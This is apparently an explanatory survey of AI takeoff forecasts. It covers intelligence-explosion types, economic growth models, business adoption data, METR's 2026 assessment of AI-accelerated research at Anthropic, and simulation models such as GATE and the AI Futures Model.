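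That reasoning is more convincing for pre-training than for later stages. The experiment covered only public collections of text, not reinforcement learning tasks, which someone still has to design and score. Chan and colleagues think AI research is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it worked. In biology, agents may have to wait for real-world results, which are slower and more expensive to get.

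## From software to chips, factories and the wider economy

A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, but AI could also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classifies takeoffs by which feedback loops drive them. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology, so each new chip does more work. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also expand chip production by building more chip factories and everything those factories need.

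| Type | What AI must automate | Delay before a gain feeds back | What eventually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Almost none for a cheaper way to run a model, but months if developers have to train a new one | The best algorithms that can run on the existing chips |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Months to years, while factories switch to the new chips | The physics of computing, such as the energy each operation needs |
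| Full-stack | All of that, plus mining, manufacturing and construction | Years at first, to build factories and power stations | Energy and raw materials |

Hardware delays are the main reason most work on fast takeoff concentrates on software. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved AI systems for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

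The physical loops could continue for much longer, though. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 powers of ten before all three loops reached their physical limits, compared with 6 to 16 for software alone. Energy leaves production a lot of room to grow. If the world's AI chips used 50 gigawatts, the sunlight reaching the Earth would carry more than three million times as much power. Forethought expects the physical loops to start gradually but thinks they could eventually become very fast.

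The type of explosion also affects who gains power. One company could carry out a software explosion in its own data centres. A full-stack explosion would involve chip makers, equipment suppliers, mining companies and power companies in many countries, and any of them could demand a share of the benefits or refuse to cooperate.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Software and chip research can accelerate together even if neither could accelerate alone. Ord treats the amount of research AI can do as roughly the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling either therefore doubles the AI labour available for both kinds of research.

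Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and r, the returns to research effort, is 0.6 in each. When cumulative effort in both fields doubles, software becomes 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.5, times as efficient, and chips become about 1.5 times as powerful. If only software improved, each doubling of its efficiency would take 59% longer than the last. Together, the two gains provide about 2.3 times as much AI labour, more than the doubling needed to sustain the pace of progress, so each doubling of labour takes 11% less time than the one before. In this simple case, progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

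The example ignores the delay before new chips reach data centres. It also assumes that research labour is the only input, but a shortage of experiments could hold both fields back.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research fields and the rest of the economy. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

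According to a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether growth becomes explosive in the model depends only on labour's current share of income, how quickly research returns diminish in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because returns to chip research have diminished unusually slowly.

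In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

The 13% threshold relies heavily on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more work on some tasks can always make up for a lack of work on others. By that formula, a thousand times as much AI work on 13% of an economy's tasks would raise output about 2.5-fold, even if people did no more of the other 87%. It is hard to believe that a hospital's output would rise that much under those conditions. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, but they show that AI could still produce explosive growth if it took over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy only just above the threshold might need many decades to reach the most dramatic growth. The result is therefore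 better evidence that explosive growth is possible than that it will happen soon.

### Robots that build robots

Automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it alone. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would sharply raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines.

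Forethought calls this process an industrial explosion and describes three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025):

- AI directs human workers, who follow its instructions in existing factories. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, robots and their factories could produce a complete copy of themselves about once a year.
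- Very small machines, built with advanced nanotechnology, eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The estimate for the last stage relies partly on comparisons with living things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and that one species of bacterium can double in under ten minutes. These examples show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could build a machine that makes computer chips and copies itself at that speed. Biology may not set the upper limit, though, because engineers can accept a short-term loss for a later gain, which evolution can't do.

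The one-year figure has a firmer basis because it concerns machines much like existing ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for instance, includes electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by making its own inputs.

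In this calculation, physical output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

The speed comes mostly from reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without people to work in them. Suppose instead an automated industrial complex can build a copy of itself with a year's output. If its owners reinvest everything, capacity doubles in 12 months. If half the output goes to consumers, capacity grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for that case.

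Robots could also pay for themselves quickly. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it recovers its price in six weeks, not counting the cost of power, repairs and the AI that controls it.

These growth rates apply to an economy that is already automated, and getting there would take longer. Few autonomous robots exist today, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. If a new robot sector started at 0.1% of current physical output and doubled every year, it would take ten years to match the existing economy. Binder expects a faster start because investors would buy up machinery, hire construction workers and convert existing factories to robot production. Even so, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again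 in the next two.

Binder assumes no new science, which probably makes the estimate too low, and leaves out the rising cost of some raw materials, which makes it too high. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If the new industries used no fossil fuels, output would double about every two years at today's costs.

The calculation applies only if AI can do any human cognitive job at a competitive cost and control robots well enough to do skilled physical work. Binder acknowledges current AI is not close to this. The tables also can't show how long it would take to get land, permits and grid connections, or to make thousands of new processes reliable without people to fix them. Such delays are a bigger problem across a whole supply chain that is supposed to copy itself each year than in a single factory.

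### The case for slow growth

Many economists expect a much more gradual change. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. An economy that grew by 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 16% larger after 30 years, an important gain that few people would notice from one year to the next. Cowen, who is not pessimistic about the technology itself, repeated the estimate in a June 2026 talk, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits*.

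One of Cowen's reasons is the Baumol effect, which would give slow-changing sectors such as government and education more and more weight in total growth. He tells people in the AI industry that sitting in on a university's faculty senate meeting would convince them.

He also expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the regulator approved drugs at the same rate, patients would not get new drugs any faster. Other obstacles include staff who dislike AI and energy shortages.

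In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines the result. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen thinks people will soon be the weakest contributors in much of the work they share with AI, so much of a better model's extra intelligence will be wasted. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of research on such weak links, gives a 19% total rise in output for a case that covers all cognitive labour. Spread over 30 years, that would add about 0.6% a year, close to Cowen's guess.

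Cowen is also cautious because new technologies, such as electricity, usually spread more slowly than well-informed observers expect. Another reason is that US growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous changes in technology. He can't fully explain this, but thinks anyone else who can't should hesitate to forecast a very different rate.

Some estimates are lower still. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, an article about Epoch AI's GATE model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast forecasts of more than 30% growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise US output by less than 2% in total over ten years. Binder objects that a well-known estimate of this size assumes AI hardly improves on its 2023 abilities.

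Cowen's arguments are strongest where people remain part of the process, as in drug trials and schools, and weaker for robot factories that sell to other robot factories. Binder accepts that babysitting might become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but points out that this would not stop factories from multiplying. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. The long record of 2% growth also comes from a period when nobody could manufacture workers.

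Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output and does not forecast GDP, because prices would change so much. A country could produce ten times as many machines while measured growth rose far less, if the machines became very cheap and households spent most of their money on human services. Cowen's forecast might then look accurate in the national accounts even while industrial and military power changed rapidly.

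Binder thinks regulation would delay automation rather than stop it, because states and countries that allowed robots would grow richer and stronger than those that didn't. But governments have long restricted profitable activities, and a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to a classification based on speed.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

The available figures fit Cowen's picture so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use is higher among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that it rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October among firms with at least 250 employees, while the averages for smaller size groups ranged from 21% to 34%.

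Other sources give much higher numbers because they measure different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

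| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| Ramp | US businesses in its records that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

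The Census figures are also hard to compare over time. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function, not just producing goods or services. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its wording, which may affect later answers.

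AI use has had little effect on most firms. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. Executives who used AI averaged only about an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or close to half a percentage point a year.

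The demand AI creates for buildings is easier to see. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs calculated 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 new jobs building data centres. Both numbers are small compared with the US workforce.

### What business surveys can miss

An explosion in AI research would not show up in any of these figures. The Census Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in the past two weeks, so an AI company would answer "yes" whether it used AI only to edit e-mails or to do all its research. Each leading AI company employs only thousands of people, so replacing all of its researchers would barely affect national employment.

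Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their newest systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. They cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Business surveys for those months show no change as abrupt. The contrast shows how quickly research inside one company can change while most firms report no effect, though more automation there doesn't prove that progress is accelerating.

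This reply limits what we can infer from the surveys about capability takeoff, but it doesn't rebut Cowen's forecast, which is about growth in the whole economy. Even if AI transformed its own development, drug regulation, the electricity grid and university governance would still slow its effects on medicine, energy and higher education.

### A fast takeoff inside a slow one

In one hypothetical scenario that combines the two, AI automates all AI research in January 2030. Over the next ten months, software becomes a thousand times as efficient, and AI goes from the level of top researchers to superintelligence. Software then improves more slowly as it nears its limits.

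| Start of year | Software efficiency | World output | Main change in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 100 | AI rapidly improves its own software |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 103 | AI designs new chips and directs some factory workers |
| 2032 | 2,000 | 108 | The new chips go into production |
| 2033 | 3,000 | 120 | Robots begin to staff new factories |
| 2034 | 3,500 | 150 | Robot factories supply most of their own machines |
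| 2035 | 3,800 | 225 | Robot factories spread worldwide |
| 2036 | 4,000 | 450 | |

The software takeoff finishes before the end of 2030, and the economy grows by an ordinary 3% that year. World output doesn't reach twice its 2030 level until late 2034. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles between 2031 and 2035, before it first doubles within a single year. An economist looking only at output would see several years of gradual acceleration, most of it after superintelligence had arrived.

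The physical stages take years here even though superintelligent AI is available from the start. Better designs help only after someone has built the machines, and the first robots have to come from factories that people still run. Very capable AI might shorten these stages by finding simpler ways to make chips or robots, or by persuading governments to waive rules. If it shortened them enough, the length of the economic takeoff would approach that of the software takeoff.

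Events would happen in a different order if software alone could not drive an explosion. In Cotra's slow view, physical technology speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, so robot production and factory construction would be earlier warning signs than in the invented history. The present boom in data centres is not yet evidence of a physical feedback loop, because people are still building them.

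## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The feedback loop in software is further along than the physical one. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. Until then, outsiders had depended mostly on what AI companies chose to tell them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

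METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says they did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

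Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each by the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a single step up when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in the rate, but the newer internal models don't fit that account. Including them raises Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

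| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At a rate of 1.9, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a comparison by METR in which Anthropic's benchmark gains over the past year matched those of the previous two years.

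The result is less certain than the 95% interval suggests, because the interval accounts only for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Other methods give estimates from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may understate its earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

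METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, somewhat less than the headline figure.

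METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to protect information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

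Outsiders can examine the published index scores and dispute the 1.9, but they can't assess the 80% in the same way because METR's reasons for it are redacted. Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about some of them.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

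A companion report compares Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

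The acceleration surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment.

### Did Anthropic catch up with OpenAI?

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve AI speeding up research, is that Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the industry's best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025, and each company sped up only once.

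This account would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 with all developers included. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes much of OpenAI's faster progress. That raises the earlier rate and makes the recent change look smaller. The account also fits METR's view that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The remaining dispute is about what keeps the pace high now. OpenAI's scores kept rising at a roughly constant rate after 2024, so a change in training methods can evidently raise the pace for some time. A year of fast progress at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence by itself that AI is the cause. METR had more evidence than its readers do. If the rate doubled again without faster growth in compute, the catch-up explanation would be much harder to defend.

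The scores could also reflect both a jump and an acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. If so, extending METR's trend of about 29 index points a year would overestimate future progress, because part of the recent gain came from a larger model and will not recur every year.

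### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up human researchers by considerably more. Cotra estimates how much more from these assumptions:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and compute is growing no faster than before. Better algorithms must supply all the extra progress, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
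2. Labour and compute for experiments are equally important in the search for better algorithms, and combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula. With experiment compute on its old path, research speeds up by only the square root of the increase in labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, sustaining it takes more labour than reaching it did, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

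Epoch AI's growth rates show where the first range comes from. Suppose compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms become 10 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by 0.70 + 1.00 = 1.70 powers of ten a year, and doubling that pace would take 3.40. Compute still supplies 0.70, so algorithms would have to supply 2.70, which is 2.7 times their old rate. That would require about 7 times as much labour, the square of 2.7. If algorithms had been improving only threefold a year, they would need to improve 3.5 times as fast, which would require 12 times as much labour.

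This calculation assumes that each extra point on the index multiplies effective compute by the same factor. It is also very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table keeps the growth rates of 5 and 10 and varies only the overall acceleration, using figures from METR's analyses. It leaves out the extra labour needed once the easier ideas are gone.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
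|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.1 times | 16 times |

The estimate also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level, as in the simple reading of METR's 80%, the increase in labour that must be attributed to AI falls from about sevenfold to about fourfold.

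The following example illustrates the third assumption with invented numbers and ignores growth in compute. At the old pace, the labour needed for further progress doubled each year, and the company doubled its staff to keep up. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, the labour needed grows by a factor of 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7, each year. Hiring still provides only a doubling, so AI must make up the rest. An uplift of about 6 times would have started the acceleration, but after six months the company would need an uplift of about 10 times to sustain the faster pace.

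Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because teams spend time coordinating and duplicate some of each other's work. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

### Self-reports and lines of code

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12 times in late 2026, close to Cotra's figure. Earlier numbers were much lower. According to wunan, a LessWrong user, the documentation for a previous model gave a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 among heavy users. An Anthropic survey in March 2026 found a median of 4. The surveys may have differed in their respondents and questions, so their results don't form a reliable trend.

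People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial with open-source software developers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Correcting for an error of that proportion would reduce 12 times to about 8 times, which is still within Cotra's range. But nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same as the tools improved and people got used to them.

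The way a company runs its survey can add to the problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Later the same month, METR (2026) still described surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because they are cheap and let researchers study questions they otherwise couldn't.

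Code output offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what this implies for research as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI gave no help with anything else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

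researcher uplift = 8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.8 times.

The answer hardly changes if code and other research work are moderately better or worse substitutes for each other. It does depend on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa considers several reasons why it might not be:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's early trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though that estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this, and for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, would bring the uplift down to around 2.
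- Researchers may ask for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project.
- Some may be spending more time on code because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute.

That is far below 10 or 12. Timing could explain part of the gap, since code output was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. But by Kwa's formula, coding alone would produce a tenfold uplift only if code output rose a hundredfold. If code output had reached 16 times the old level by October, a tenfold uplift would also have required researchers to do about six times as much of their other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Either AI had become very useful for that work within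 a few months, or the figures of 10 and 12 are too high.

Kwa also estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the speed of research and development. Cotra's requirement is higher mainly because it accounts for training compute continuing to grow at its old rate and for ideas becoming harder to find.

The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision has risen from 1% to 26%, but this alone suggests only a modest speedup. If that work had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive. To be ten times as productive, they would also have to finish the other 74%, where they work more closely with AI, in about a seventh of the time. Some of the 26% may also be work that nobody would have done without AI.

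The share is more useful as a sign of how close full automation is. It rose 25 percentage points in five months, but the work that still needs close supervision probably includes the hardest parts of research. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

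### Why the pace is getting harder to measure

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published an update on models available to the public (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its title, models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and those skills are becoming harder to measure.

METR's time-horizon tests depend on knowing how long each task takes people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing enough people on such tasks would be slow and expensive, and errors in the estimated times directly affect the measured horizon.

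The update also includes more open-ended work, on which AI did worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but reinforcement learning is harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

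These results limit what METR's doubling implies for takeoff. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and AI could become much better at those while its research taste lagged behind. People would then still choose what to work on while AI did more and more of the work. This could speed up research a great deal without reaching the milestone at which AI can replace human researchers altogether.

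A skill that a computer can't score also takes more effort to track. METR's researchers had to read the proposed tests and decide whether any were useful, and another group might have judged them more generously. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Familiar benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of them, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

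Controlled trials compare work done with AI to the same kind of work done without it, but METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, a trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. It is hard to tell how long any one task took when someone supervises several AI agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

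### Davidson's reading of the evidence

The assessment bears on how soon AI will do all AI research and on whether progress will then keep accelerating, two questions that people often treat as one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster.

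He changes his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the combined strength of three links in the feedback loop is high enough: better AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI.

Davidson has changed his view most on the supply of labour. He now thinks the link between AI capability and useful research work is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have brought a large increase in that work.

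The link from labour to total effort is also stronger than Davidson thought, though by less. Some economists expect limited compute for experiments to constrain research so much that extra labour hardly helps. Davidson thinks the strictest versions of this view are ruled out because Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled without faster compute growth. How much this evidence rules out depends on which estimate of the acceleration is right. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double the pace of algorithmic research. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times exceeds that limit, but an overall acceleration of 1.4 times would require algorithms to improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which is within it.

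Shortages of compute could also start to matter later, as labour continues to grow. Davidson always found that version of the objection the most plausible, and the new evidence doesn't rule it out. The evidence also doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped getting larger, since some advances may appear only at new scales. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which counts somewhat against both worries, but the details are redacted.

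In the last link, from research effort to better AI, reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a while. A given amount of effort therefore produced more improvement than Davidson expected, but only a little more if AI's labour caused most of the acceleration. Someone who doubts that AI caused it would need to raise their estimate of the returns to research effort further, because the faster progress still needs an explanation. They could accept nostalgebraist's account and conclude that new training methods bring higher returns than past research suggested. Those returns may not last, because a company can introduce large-scale reinforcement learning only once.

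Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if that pace never increases, and doubts that people could cope with it.

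## What models and forecasters predict

Several groups have built computer models that simulate all or most of a takeoff by combining the drivers of AI progress, the feedback loop and its limits. The four that matter most in the current debate are Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's GATE, the AI Futures Model and a much smaller model from METR. They differ most in how they estimate the level of capability AI needs to do AI research.

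### Davidson's model and the 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's model, from 2023, starts with two guesses. One is the effective compute needed to train AI that could readily automate every cognitive task, which he put at 10<sup>36</sup> operations with the algorithms of 2020. The other is the gap between that amount and the amount needed for 20% of tasks, which he put at a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew at a steady rate, then

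years from 20% to 100% of tasks = gap in powers of ten ÷ powers of ten gained each year.

At a 15-fold increase per year, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years. A 100-fold gap would take about 1.7 years, and a million-fold gap about five.

In the model the rate is not steady, because companies reinvest what AI produces. Each simulated year goes roughly like this:

1. Companies train the largest model they can afford. Its training compute, multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms, determines what share of tasks AI can do.
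2. AI does those tasks in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, as far as the world's chips allow.
3. The extra research improves algorithms and chips, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. As AI becomes more valuable, companies spend more on chips and research, so the next year's model can be larger.

At Davidson's best guess, going from 20% to 100% takes about three years.

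The gap is the model's weakest assumption, since nobody can measure it until AI can do all the tasks. The estimate of 10<sup>36</sup> operations can also be criticized because it relies on comparisons with the human brain. AI Futures thinks benchmark results now provide better evidence, though it considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good. In about 2000, for example, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both used this method to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But other forecasts made this way vary widely: Hans Moravec's, from 1988, gave a date of 2010, and Cotra's, from 2020, gave 2050.

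Compute and algorithms have also both improved faster than Davidson expected. His original settings gave AGI in 2040, but with updated figures the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds leads to a more basic objection. If a small change in design can unlock a large new ability, the share of tasks AI can do may not rise smoothly with effective compute, and the real gap could be far smaller than 10,000.

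### GATE and the wider economy

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, estimates the compute needed for AGI in much the same way but uses a fuller model of the economy, in which automation raises output and part of that output funds investment in more chips and research. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures.

Many models assume how spending on AI will grow, but in GATE it depends on how AI has already affected the economy. Suppose the world spends 1% of its output, or $1 trillion a year, on AI. If automation doubles world output, the same 1% becomes $2 trillion, and investors may choose to spend a larger share because the returns are higher.

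This makes GATE more useful than the other models for questions about growth and investment, but its forecasts depend on how investors behave. The model assumes that they anticipate what automation will be worth and spend accordingly. Real investors have to guess, and if they are too cautious, AI could arrive later than GATE predicts even if every technical assumption is right. AI Futures also notes that GATE and Davidson's model both continue past full automation of AI research, though their developers don't claim that the models describe that period well.

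### The AI Futures Model in December 2025

The AI Futures Model simulates that later period in more detail. In the model, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers.

The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length that the forecasters thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is quicker than the last. AI Futures reports that if every doubling took the same time, Kokotajlo's settings would give an AC in 2034, five years later than with his preferred curve.

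Once AI can do all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste helps by getting more out of each experiment. The time from an Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) therefore depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

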